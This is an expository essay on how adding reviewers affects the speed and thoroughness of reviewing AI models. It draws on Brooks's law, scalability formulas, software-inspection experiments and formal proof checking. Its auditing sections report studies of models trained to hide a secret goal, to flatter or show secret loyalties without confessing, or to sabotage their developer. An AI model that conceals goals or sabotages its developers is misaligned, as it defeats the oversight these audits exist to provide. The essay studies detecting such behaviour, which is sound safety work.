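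### Later than what?

Brooks's own example supports a weaker claim than his law. Three people have nine person-months of work left when two others join, and one of the three spends a month training them. By the rule above, the newcomers make up for the lost month of work after a month and a half. All five would finish in 2.4 months, while the original three would have needed three months. Brooks adds that the team must divide the work afresh, which wastes some of what it has done, and must test more at the end. This wasted and additional work would have to exceed three person-months before the new people delayed the project. Even if they sped it up, the project would still miss its original deadline.

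McConnell, a software engineer who often repeated Brooks's law before rejecting it, objects mainly that lateness is measured against estimates, and the estimates are terrible. He cites a survey in which the average business system overran its schedule by 120%, and says people on most projects believe the work is 90% complete throughout the last half of its duration. A manager who thinks the work will end in three weeks therefore refuses to hire, and six months later wishes he had. McConnell argues that the law holds only in the final phase of a project, and that managers believe they are in that phase far more often than they are.

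Reviewers have even less idea of how much work remains, because one unexpected result can add weeks of follow-up. If they tend to underestimate it, as programmers do, a laboratory may turn away newcomers who would have done more work than it took to train them. But if a rule fixes the review's end date, everyone knows the last day on which it makes sense for a newcomer to join.

McConnell also doubts that training takes as long as Brooks assumes. He calls Brooks's example "absurdly conservative", because three people cannot do so much in two months that a newcomer needs a month to catch up. This objection is weaker for reviews, because a new reviewer has to learn not only what the other reviewers have done but also the model itself, which was already complete on the first day. McConnell also cites a recommendation from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory to start with a few senior people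 and add staff once the requirements and architecture are mostly settled. This advice does apply to reviews, where a small group of experienced reviewers could map out a model before others join.

Tarek Abdel-Hamid had already tested the law with a computer simulation in the late 1980s. His model linked hiring, training, communication and schedule pressure, so that a change in one affected the others. In the simulation, adding people to a late project always raised its cost but did not always delay it further.

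QSM's *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law*, a short summary from a software estimation company, reports a similar pattern in records of finished projects. Large projects with big teams did not take notably longer than average, but they had more defects and cost more, from three times the average for systems of 50,000 lines to almost eight times for systems of a million. QSM compares large teams with average ones, not projects before and after staff were added, and managers may give the biggest teams to projects that are already in trouble. Still, the finding about defects matters for oversight, because a review that takes on many people in a hurry might meet its deadline but miss more faults, which in effect lowers the standard of "well enough".

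### A speed-up that falls

Under Amdahl's law, extra people eventually stop helping, but they never do harm. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, added a term in the 1990s that allows for harm. His universal scalability law gives the speed-up of N workers as

S(N) = N/(1 + α(N−1) + βN(N−1))

α covers waiting for something only one worker can use at a time. For reviewers, that might be a single expert everybody consults. β covers the work of keeping every pair of workers consistent, so the formula multiplies it by N(N−1), which is twice the number of pairs. If β is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of α.

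The speed-up is greatest when N is √((1−α)/β). With α at 0.05 and β at 0.005, the fastest team has 14 people and works about 5.5 times as fast as one person, while a team of 30 works only 4.4 times as fast. When N reaches (1−α)/β, here 190 people, the team is no faster than one person. The table gives the speed-up for three values of β, with α at 0.05 throughout.

| Reviewers | β = 0 (Amdahl's law) | β = 0.00125 | β = 0.005 |
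|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 5.5 | 1.8 |

Cutting β to a quarter doubles the best team size, to about 28, but raises the maximum speed-up only from 5.5 to 8.5, because α still applies. The columns differ little for a team of five, so a laboratory could have substantial coordination overhead and not notice it until the team had grown well past ten.

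Gunther devised the law for computers, where processors may have to keep their copies of the same data consistent. Its last term is doubtful for people, since most pairs in a large organisation never need to speak. Capiluppi and Adams, in *Reassessing Brooks' Law for the Free Software Community*, examined ten years of records from KDE, a large free-software project. They linked any two developers who had changed the same file, and counted the link as stronger the more files both had changed. The links were strong while KDE had fewer than ten developers, and about half as strong when it had between 50 and 230 and the community had split into teams. Capiluppi and Adams conclude that the communication burden Brooks described falls on the core developers and much less on everyone else.

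In the KDE data, however, the links were sometimes six times as strong with more than 250 developers as with ten, probably because some people worked on several parts of the project and connected its teams. A shared file also does not show that developers spent time coordinating, since two people can edit one without communicating. The study left out email and chat, where much of the coordination takes place, and it did not examine newcomers' ramp-up.

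Reviewers who search separate parts of a model can probably avoid most of the pairs, as KDE's outer developers did. The few who combine the findings have to notice when one group's result changes the meaning of another's, so they can't avoid the pairs, and β may be quite large for them.

### Output and team size in open-source software

Version histories record who changed which line of a program and when, so researchers can use them to compare the output of teams of very different sizes. In 2014 Didier Sornette, Thomas Maillart and Giacomo Ghezzi found that output grew faster than the number of contributors, and put "1 + 1 = 2.5" in their title. But in 2016 Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer found that output per person fell as teams grew. In the power law from growth economics, these results correspond to a λ above 1 in the earlier study and below 1 in the later one.

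In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement. Most projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, are tiny, and about four-fifths of those they sampled from had eight developers or fewer. They therefore sorted the projects into ten bands by team size and took similar numbers from most of them. This gave 201 projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people and more than three million recorded changes. They divided each project's history into 42-week periods and measured output in eight ways, from the number of changes to the complexity of the code.

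Output per person was lower in larger teams on all eight measures. When Gote and colleagues held constant the number of teammates whose code each developer edited and the share of edits made to other people's code, doubling the team was associated with 22% to 30% less output per person, so total output still rose by 40% to 56%.

They think the opposite finding may be an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. Developers who edit the code of many colleagues tend to be more productive, and in small teams, such developers become more common as the team grows. A sample of mostly small teams can therefore show output per person rising with team size, even though output per person falls with size among teams whose members have the same number of contacts. This is a conjecture about the earlier studies, and three of the four people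 who wrote the 2022 paper also wrote the 2016 one, so they have an interest in defending its result.

The adjusted figures correspond to a λ between 0.48 and 0.64. They are probably too low for deciding whether to enlarge a team, because the adjustment holds members' contacts constant, but contacts tend to increase with team size, at least up to about 50 people. Without the adjustment, the data give a λ between 0.66 and 0.80, so doubling a team goes with 58% to 74% more output. If those values held across the whole range, a hundred times as many people would produce about 20 to 40 times as much.

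Team size on its own accounts for at most 11% of the variation in output per person, and among small teams that output varies by a factor of about 10,000. Big open-source projects also attract many people who make one small change and leave, which lowers the average without slowing anyone down. The results may also depend on the tool used to extract the data. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three studies of software repositories with four different extraction tools, including the one Gote and colleagues had used. The conclusions of two studies stayed the same with every tool, but in the third, the tools produced such different data that the conclusion changed.

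These studies make the steep fall in Gunther's formula look unlikely for loosely organised work. In the adjusted model, total output shows no peak even in the largest teams. But the studies measure how much code a team changes in 42 weeks, which is closer to throughput than to latency. Open-source contributors also choose their own tasks and rarely have to agree on one verdict by a deadline. A λ of 0.7 for their output is compatible with a high λ for finding separate faults and almost no reduction in the time it takes to explain one fault.

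### Teams of AI agents

It is hard to hire hundreds of reviewers for an experiment, but researchers can run the same task with different numbers of AI agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools. These tests are evidence about agents, and a result applies to people only if its cause also applies to them.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations of models from 2025. In one kind, the agents worked separately and their results were combined. In the other three, the agents had a coordinator, debated with one another, or both. On financial analysis, which splits naturally into separate lines of research, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every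 kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. The logs of that task show that a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while a team did worse because it gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, which neither job needed, and then put its effort into messages between them.

The contrast supports the general idea that a task's structure determines whether extra workers help. The losses are weaker evidence about adding reviewers, because Kim and colleagues gave every configuration the same total computing budget. Larger teams had less computation per agent, whereas a laboratory that hires reviewers adds working time. Kim and colleagues also measured success rather than speed. Their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases.

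Some of the results bear on how to organise a review. Teams helped least where a single agent already did well, and where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to lower the success rate. Messages and other coordination added 58% to the work when agents only handed in their results, and 515% when they answered to a coordinator and also talked among themselves. By a measure based on wasted computation, coordination failures multiplied errors about 17 times in teams where nobody checked the results before combining them, and about four times in teams with a coordinator. The difference in finished work was much smaller, with the teams' overall error rates only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

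Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, set out to test Brooks's idea. They gave eight web-programming tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents and counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent, and the paper describes this as the efficient size. That is a strange measure of efficiency for a fixed task, because total token use rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent always used the fewest tokens. The scaling test also did not record whether larger teams finished sooner or did better work.

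Wu and colleagues then organised their agents on the model of Brooks's "surgical team", in which specialists support one person in charge and deal with one another as little as possible. This did about as well as other systems with similar token use, but took longer. When one coordinator handles every message, fewer pairs of agents have to communicate (a lower β in Gunther's terms), but messages queue for the coordinator (a higher α).

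As Trammell points out, adding AI agents to a project also requires much less training than adding people. But a new copy of a model still needs information about what has happened since the work began.

### Teams trained in advance

If adding newcomers during a review would slow it too much, a laboratory or a regulator can train them before it starts. This standing team would move from one model to the next. It would already have its tools, and its members would know whom to ask about what. The outside evaluators in Amodei's proposal could work this way and learn some of what they need while the model was still in training.

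This reply answers Brooks only in part. The team must still coordinate, and its members must still wait for one another's results. Nobody outside the development team is a veteran of a new model, either. The five veterans in the example already knew the system when the newcomers arrived, while a standing team knows only the new model's predecessor.

The team gains more when more of its earlier training still applies. Suppose learning a model from nothing takes eight weeks, and a share s of what the team learned about the last model carries over. The team then needs 8(1−s) weeks to catch up. If s is three-quarters, ten reviewers catch up in two weeks and can do about 66 person-weeks of review before a 60-day wait ends. If s is one-quarter, they need six weeks and can do only about 26 person-weeks. A team of ten starting from nothing would do fewer than six person-weeks.

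Test procedures, software tools and general knowledge of how neural networks compute should mostly survive. Knowledge of one model's quirks may not, and some of it could mislead reviewers, who might, for instance, stop testing for a fault because the previous model never had it. More of the old knowledge would presumably apply to a successor built by the same methods from similar data than to one with a new design. This suggests s will be lowest when a new model differs most from the last, which is also when understanding it matters most.

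Studies of software developers give mixed hints. The developers Zhou and Mockus studied kept improving for three years, but the data don't show how much of that skill would have transferred to another project. Gote and colleagues found that people produce less when they work on code that others wrote. Across their eight measures, an increase of ten percentage points in the share of edits to other people's code was associated with 10% to 28% less output per person. Reviewers always work on something others made, and increasingly AI has made part of it. If AI systems write most of the code, as Anthropic reports they do for its own code, fewer employees will be able to explain the new model to the review team.

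Faster development would make matters worse. A team that needs four weeks to catch up with each model will have no time for anything else if a new one arrives every four weeks. A laboratory could cover more models by employing two teams and giving each every second model, but each team would then face a bigger change and take longer to catch up. If three-quarters of a team's knowledge still applies after one generation and the losses compound, only 56% still applies after two, and a catch-up that would have taken two weeks takes three and a half.

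Standing teams also lose members. If two of ten reviewers leave each year and their replacements need six months to become useful, on average one of the ten is in training at any time, and the others spend some of their time teaching. This lost time is small compared with the time lost by doubling a team in the middle of a review, and well-kept records would reduce it further. McConnell says that projects with good documentation and design can add people later, and with less risk, than chaotic ones.

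A laboratory could measure s the next time it finishes a model. It would give the model to two equally skilled groups of reviewers, only one of which had worked on the model's predecessor. The groups would work separately, and the laboratory would record how long each took to predict the model's behaviour in untested cases to the same standard. If the experienced group needed two weeks and the other eight, three-quarters of the training would have carried over. Repeating the comparison over several generations would show whether that share was shrinking as the models changed.

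## Searching for separate faults with many reviewers

A newcomer who cannot yet explain why a model behaves as it does may still notice that it gave a user instructions for making a weapon. Extra reviewers should help most in finding faults like this, because they don't have to wait for each other's results and only one of them has to notice the fault. Software engineers have studied this kind of search since the 1970s, and their experiments generally support the idea, though extra reviewers often find fewer faults than simple probability predicts.

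### The detection formula

Suppose each reviewer finds a given fault with probability p, independently of the others. One reviewer misses it with probability 1−p, and all n reviewers miss it with probability (1−p)^n. On average, the team therefore finds a share of the faults equal to

1 − (1−p)^n

With p at 0.3, one reviewer finds 30% of the faults, five find 83% and ten find 97%. The tenth reviewer adds only about one percentage point.

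Finding at least 95% of the faults takes nine such searches. If each search takes a week, nine reviewers working at the same time finish in a week, while one person would need nine weeks, even if they could approach the material afresh each time. The work has no serial fraction, so the speed-up is nine. A larger team could finish in less than a week by having each person search only part of the material.

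The formula assumes that reviewers' successes are independent and that all faults are equally hard to find. Neither assumption is likely to be true. People with the same training or tools tend to have shared blind spots, which are faults that all of them tend to miss. The table compares the formula with a case where a fifth of the faults are invisible to everyone, and with a case where half the faults are easy to find (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.1).

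| Reviewers | All faults p = 0.3 | One fifth in a blind spot | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 69% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 83% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80% | 94% |

Adding reviewers eventually finds faults that are only hard to spot, but if a fifth of the faults are in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, they will never find more than 80%. With five reviewers, the results in the two cases look almost the same.

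The best-known test of the formula concerns faults that make a program hard to use. Nielsen and Landauer fitted it to 11 studies in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993). In five, experimenters watched people use a program, and in the other six, evaluators judged the design against established principles. The formula fitted most of the studies very well. The average p was 0.31, but it ranged from 0.12 to 0.58.

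Much of that range came from differences in expertise. Three groups evaluated the same telephone banking system, and p was 0.21 for people who were not usability specialists, 0.38 for specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew this kind of system. By the formula, finding 95% of the problems would take 13 people from the first group, seven from the second or four from the third. The non-specialists' curve also levelled off at about 12 problems, compared with 16 for both specialist groups. Non-specialists may all be unable to find a few of the problems, or they may find them only rarely, which would produce much the same pattern.

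Tests of an office program give clearer evidence that some faults are much harder to find than others. Fifteen users found 145 problems, 76 of which appeared in only one person's test. If each user had the same chance of finding every problem, at the fitted p of 0.12, only about 50 should have appeared just once. The tests therefore probably missed more problems than the 21 the formula implied.

### Knowing when to stop

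Nielsen and Landauer also used the formula to estimate how many faults remain. If one reviewer finds *a* faults on average and two reviewers together find *b* distinct faults, then *p* is 2 − *b*/*a* and the total number of faults is *a*/*p*. Estimates from two or three reviewers are unreliable, but in Nielsen and Landauer's data the typical error fell to about 11% with five reviewers and 5% with ten.

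This method fails if all the reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose a model has 50 faults and no reviewer can see ten of them. If p is 0.3 for the other 40, one reviewer finds 12 on average and a pair finds 20.4. From those two averages, the method estimates that p is 0.3 and that there are 40 faults in total. After ten reviewers have found 39 faults, they will believe that one is left, when 11 are. Their lists will overlap more as the search goes on, but will contain no sign of the ten faults that none of them can see.

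Reviewers can look for a blind spot by asking someone with different training or tools to search, or by having a colleague plant faults and counting how many they miss. But the colleague can plant only the kinds of fault he or she has thought of.

### Inspection experiments

In a software inspection, several people read a document or piece of code and list its defects. They usually meet to pool their lists, and the author then makes the repairs. In N-fold inspection, N separate teams inspect the same document, and one moderator merges their reports and removes duplicates. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) write in *A Review of Software Inspections* that the method is based on the assumption that one team finds only a fraction of the defects and that different teams mostly find different ones.

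Schneider, Martin and Tsai, who invented N-fold inspection, tested it in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (1992). They put a known number of faults into a document describing what a program should do, and gave it to nine independent teams. The experiment confirmed an earlier pilot study's findings that formal inspection detects a small share of the faults in such documents and that using several teams has advantages.

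A larger experiment on real code gave a less encouraging result. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) covers 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for telephone-switching software. For each piece of code, averaging about 300 lines, the researchers drew one, two or four reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They sometimes had two separate teams inspect the same code.

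Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two. Two teams of two also found no more than one team of four. This is odd because the reviewers rarely found the same defects (the median overlap between their lists was zero), and members of four-person teams each found about as many as members of two-person teams. Doubling the number of reviewers should therefore nearly double the total from their separate reading.

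Porter and colleagues think the gain may have disappeared in the meetings. About 30% of the defects first came up there, and larger teams did not find more this way. Four-person teams also rejected more of the issues their members had raised, possibly including some real defects. The code may instead have had few defects left to find, but then the four reviewers' lists should have overlapped heavily. Chance may also have played a part, since only 13 inspections used four reviewers and a typical piece of code yielded three or four defects. A later analysis of the project found that the particular reviewers, code authors and pieces of code accounted for much more of the variation than how the inspections were organised.

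If meetings were the cause, a simple remedy is to collect each reviewer's findings separately. The 1995 review reports that people in meetings may leave the work to others, go along with the majority, or keep quiet for fear of looking stupid. Each of these makes the reviewers' findings less independent. The review describes an alternative in which the author meets each reviewer alone, so that no reviewer can talk another out of a correct finding. Reviewers of an AI model could likewise hand in their lists before discussing them.

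The Lucent experiment also measured elapsed time. Adding reviewers to a single team did not lengthen the wait before the meeting, and the median wait was about ten working days in most arrangements. It rose to 20 days when two pairs of reviewers inspected the code in turn and the author repaired it in between, although only four inspections ran this way. The longer wait fits the earlier argument about critical paths, since the second pair could not start until the repairs were done. The repairs did not clearly increase the number of defects found.

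More reviewers also produce more false alarms. In the Lucent data, only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted while reading alone were real defects. About half needed no change at all, and most of the others concerned style or maintenance. Suppose there are 100 real faults, each reviewer finds 30 of them, and the same 13% applies. Each reviewer then reports about 230 issues. The tenth reviewer's list contains about one real fault that nobody else has found and about 200 false alarms. Somebody has to sort through every list, so the work keeps growing even after reviewers have almost stopped finding new faults.

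### Giving each reviewer a different role

If reviewers miss the same faults because they read in the same way, a manager can ask them to read in different ways. In perspective-based reading, one person reads a requirements document as a future user, another as a tester and another as a designer. Each reviewer does some of that role's work, such as writing test cases, and notes where the document makes it difficult.

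Researchers tried this with software professionals at NASA in 1994 and 1995. Each participant first reviewed documents in their usual way and then, after training, reviewed different documents from one of the three perspectives. The researchers simulated teams by combining the lists of three people, so no findings could be lost in team meetings. In the 1995 experiment, the perspective teams found 62% of the planted defects in general documents, such as a specification for a cash machine, compared with 48% for teams who read in their usual way. In NASA's own documents, they found 85% compared with 79%. In the 1994 trial, the perspective teams found 53% compared with 44% in the general documents, but there was almost no difference in the NASA documents.

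The improvement may not have come from the variety of roles. Everyone used the usual method first and the new one second, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Any careful reading method might also raise p for each person without making the reviewers differ more. In a later partial replication, 30 graduate students read from the three perspectives, and neither the number of defects they found nor which ones they found differed significantly by perspective.

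It is therefore unclear whether telling people to play different roles makes their blind spots differ. Choosing people with different knowledge seems more reliable, and the banking study suggests that it can make a large difference. A team reviewing an AI model could combine specialists in biology and computer security with people who can trace the model's internal computations.

### Many eyes

Open-source projects may seem ideal for parallel search because anyone can read their code. The programmer Eric Raymond argued in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", because a bug that is hard for one person may be easy for another who thinks differently. On this view, adding people reduces the shared blind spot as well as increasing the number of searches.

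Raymond reports a correction from Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. Torvalds pointed out that the person who understands and fixes a bug is usually not the one who first noticed it, and he thought finding it was the harder part. That may often be true of programs, where a developer who can reproduce a crash can usually trace its cause. It seems less likely to be true of neural networks, because a researcher can reproduce a model's bad behaviour every time and still not know why it happens.

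In 2013, Peter Rigby and Christian Bird compared code review at Microsoft, AMD, projects led by Google, and open-source communities, and found that most had settled on about two reviewers per change. They also found that reviewers spent more effort discussing and solving problems than listing defects. With p at 0.3, a third reviewer would still find another 15% of the faults, but that may not be worth an engineer's time when most faults are easy to fix later. In one of Nielsen and Landauer's examples, four evaluations gave the most benefit relative to cost, but up to 16 were still worth paying for. If a missed fault in an AI system could do much more harm than a confusing menu, it would make sense to use many more reviewers than a software project does.

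In 2009, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested a version of Raymond's claim on Red Hat's distribution of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security vulnerability as files changed by fewer. This does not refute Raymond, because people who change a file are not necessarily searching it for faults, and each change can introduce a new one. Large and complicated files may also have both more developers and more vulnerabilities. But the result shows that the number of people who have worked on something is a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone has examined it. The same caution applies to an AI company that counts everyone who has used a model internally as a reviewer.

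### Pooled audits of AI models

An auditing game applies the idea of planted faults to AI. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it. In 2025, Anthropic gave human research teams a model that it had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. But each person can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to run it hundreds of times.

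In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game. Each agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools for examining its internal computations. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

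According to the detection formula, if each attempt succeeds independently 13% of the time, four attempts produce at least one correct answer 43% of the time, and ten do so 75% of the time. A pool of more than about four agents therefore did worse than the formula predicts. One possible reason is that copies of the same model tend to fix on the same wrong hypotheses. Another is that an agent found the right answer, but the process that combined the findings did not pick it out. The formula assumes that everyone recognises a fault once somebody has found it, but a hidden goal has to be inferred from many clues, and others may reasonably doubt the inference.

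Anthropic adds that it used this game both to develop and to test the agents, so they may succeed less often on other models. The agents also failed in ways that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, which makes them imperfect substitutes for human teams.

The paper also describes an agent that searches more widely by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read. As in the Lucent inspections, the search was easy to expand, but each extra report took up human time.

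A year later, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigating agent on 56 models with planted behaviours. Each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, was trained into four models in different ways. The models had also been trained not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its final guesses, at most ten, was right. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than half the time with the best tools, which used another model to write a wide range of prompts.

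With an average discovery rate of 37%, how much a team finds depends on whether separate attempts find different behaviours. Five independent attempts would find 90% of the behaviours on average if each behaviour had a 37% chance of discovery every time, but only 37% if every attempt found the same ones. The results lie between these extremes. The agent reliably found flattery and other behaviours that appear in nearly every reply, but it often missed those that appear only in certain contexts, and sometimes never saw them at all.

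In one group of models, the agent never found the opposition to AI regulation through conversation alone, but found it 88% of the time with a tool that answers questions about a model's internal computations. The 16 failures with conversation alone don't prove that the chance of success was zero, since a method that works 5% of the time would still fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Still, changing the method helped far more than repeating it would have. A laboratory with money for ten more reviewers might learn more from hiring two who use different tools.

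Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools reliably produced evidence of the hidden behaviour but did not improve the agent's performance. The agent used the tools too seldom, followed false leads, or mistook the behaviour it saw for an ordinary quirk. The researchers conclude that verifying evidence is harder than uncovering it.

People working with an agent have done well on an easier problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor and an auditing agent five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor identified all three and accused neither of the harmless ones. Random labelling would get all five right only one time in 32. But the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence about how auditing would work on a model that conceals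 its behaviour.

### Local faults and faults of the whole

The formula fits a fault best when the fault appears in one place and anyone who sees it knows it is wrong, as with a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. A colleague can confirm such a finding in minutes. Adding reviewers helps until the only faults left are in their shared blind spot, which can be made smaller by including people with different skills or tools.

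In a different kind of AuditBench behaviour, the model gives only enthusiastic feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. A reviewer who mentions working there sees a friendly reply, while one who doesn't sees an ordinary one. Neither has reason to report a fault, because the fault lies in the difference between the two replies. The agent discovered the pattern when a tool led the model to write messages its users might send. Some of these mentioned Anthropic, and the agent could then compare the model's replies to both kinds of user.

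Dividing the work makes it harder to find a fault that is visible only to someone who has read two particular documents. If ten reviewers each read a different tenth of the material, the chance that the same person reads both documents is one in ten. With a hundred reviewers, each reading a hundredth, it is one in a hundred. If a single document is enough to reveal the fault, some reviewer will read that document in either case.

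If each of the ten reviewers reads a random half of the material, the team does five times as much reading as it would with no overlap. There is then a 94% chance that at least one reviewer reads both of the documents that a fault depends on. If the fault depends on five documents, the chance falls to 27%, and even a reviewer who has read all five may not connect them.

Reviewers could instead post what they find on a shared list, so that somebody else can connect the pieces. This works when each piece looks strange on its own, but much less well when each looks normal, because nobody would think to post a friendly reply. Somebody has to suspect that the model treats people differently before the team can divide up the comparisons needed to check.

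## Checking a result without understanding it

A long mathematical proof can also contain a fault that shows only when someone compares two distant pages. But mathematicians write proofs so that readers can check each step against the earlier ones it relies on. Checking a proof should therefore be easier to divide than searching for odd behaviour in a model. Mathematics also has unusually good records of who checked a result, how long the checking took and who understood the result afterwards.

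### Referees and long proofs

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A journal divided his 200-page manuscript among six referees, one chapter each. One referee, Nicholas Katz, spent the summer going through his chapter line by line with a colleague, Luc Illusie, and emailing Wiles questions. Near the end of August he asked one that Wiles could not answer, and it exposed a gap in the proof.

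Katz could find the gap without checking the other chapters because the missing step was in his own. Wiles took another year to close it, working alone and then with Richard Taylor, a former student, until he saw that an approach he had abandoned years earlier would work. More referees might have found the gap sooner, but they would have done little to speed up the repair. Anthropic says the published proof is 129 pages long and took months to verify. Number theorists also came to understand the proof well enough to build on it, and by 2001 Taylor and three others had extended its method to a whole class of curves that Wiles had covered only in part.

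In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees worked on it for four years and then declared themselves 99% sure. They had run out of energy, and an editor told Hales that they would never be able to certify the whole proof.

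When referees divide a proof into many steps, small doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of containing an error that its reader missed, the chance that the whole proof is free of errors is only 37%. To be 99% sure of the whole, the referees would have to be about 99.999% sure of each step. Many errors can be repaired, so the theorem is usually more likely to be true than the proof is to be free of errors.

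A proof divided among many people can also have gaps between its parts. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in several hundred papers, mostly between 1955 and 1983, when Daniel Gorenstein announced it complete. But the proof for one case, the "quasithin" groups, relied on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Mathematicians used the theorem for two decades before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than a thousand pages. Referees checked individual papers, and none of them had the job of checking that the papers together covered every case. Few people have understood the whole argument. A project to write it out in one place began publishing in 1994 and was still unfinished three decades later.

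The work of checking Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of a, b and their sum, was hard to divide. In 2012 he posted four papers, totaling about 500 pages, in his own vocabulary. A referee could not start with a late chapter, because its terms depended on all the earlier chapters. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in Kyoto in 2018 and concluded that the proof of one result, Corollary 3.12, did not work. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory, and his own institute's journal published the papers in 2021. Experts still disagree about that step, and more readers would probably just add to both sides. Lean (2026) includes a formal version of Mochizuki's theory in a list of projects. If it succeeded, it would settle the dispute, because a computer would have checked the step.

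### How a proof assistant divides the work

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Most of the recent work uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2015. Several people can share the work of a proof in Lean. An example is Euclid's theorem that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n.

The project leader splits the proof into two lemmas, or intermediate results. The first is that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, and the second is that no prime up to n divides n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. She states both in Lean and writes "sorry" in place of each proof, which makes Lean accept the lemmas provisionally. Then she proves the theorem from them. The first lemma implies that n! + 1 has a prime divisor, and the second implies that this divisor is larger than n. Lean can check this argument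 before anyone has proved either lemma.

Two contributors can now prove the lemmas at the same time. Each needs to know the definitions and the statement of one lemma, but not what the other is doing or why anyone wants the result. As Xataka explains, a large part of Lean called the elaborator translates what they write into a minimal language, and a small part called the kernel checks the translation step by step. A mistake in the elaborator normally does no harm, because the kernel rejects the resulting faulty proof. When both lemmas are done, the leader has Lean list the assumptions the theorem depends on. Any remaining "sorry" appears in the list. A gap like the one in the classification of finite simple groups could not have gone unnoticed in such a system.

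People generally discover mistakes in the middle of a formal proof when they try to complete it. If the leader had written that every whole number has a prime divisor, her contributor would have got stuck, because 1 has none. But they can miss a mistake in the final statement. If she had left out the words "larger than n", Lean would have accepted a proof that a prime exists, which is true but is not Euclid's theorem. An expert therefore has to read the final statement and every definition it uses, which takes some knowledge of the system's conventions. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero.

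### Projects that used proof assistants

Hales responded to his referees by starting Flyspeck, a project to check his entire proof by computer. It ran from January 2003 to August 2014 and involved more than 20 people using two older proof assistants. The longest calculations took about 5,000 processor-hours, but they were independent, so many processors could run them at once. People took much longer than the machines because they had to write the argument in a form that a computer could check. Hales and his colleagues also published a list of errors in the original proof, all of which were repairable.

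Scholze later had a similar worry about a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that the proof was "some very convoluted thing with many moving parts". In 2020 he asked Lean users to check it, in what became the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for the argument. A team led by Johan Commelin took about half a year to confirm the part that worried Scholze, and finished the rest in 2022. According to Lean's presentation, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze came to understand it better, because answering questions about it showed him what made the argument work. Verification can therefore help with understanding, at least when someone who already understands most of the proof can explain it.

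Terence Tao organised two projects that were easier to divide. In November 2023 he and three colleagues proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers whose sums overlap heavily. According to Computational Complexity (2026), he ran the formalisation with volunteers who filled in the details. They finished in about three weeks. For his Equational Theories Project, he took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and asked, for every ordered pair, whether the first implies the second, which made 22,028,942 questions. Contributors settled all of them with a mixture of human and automated proofs, and Lean checked every answer. No person could have read all the answers, and there was little reason to, since most were of no individual interest.

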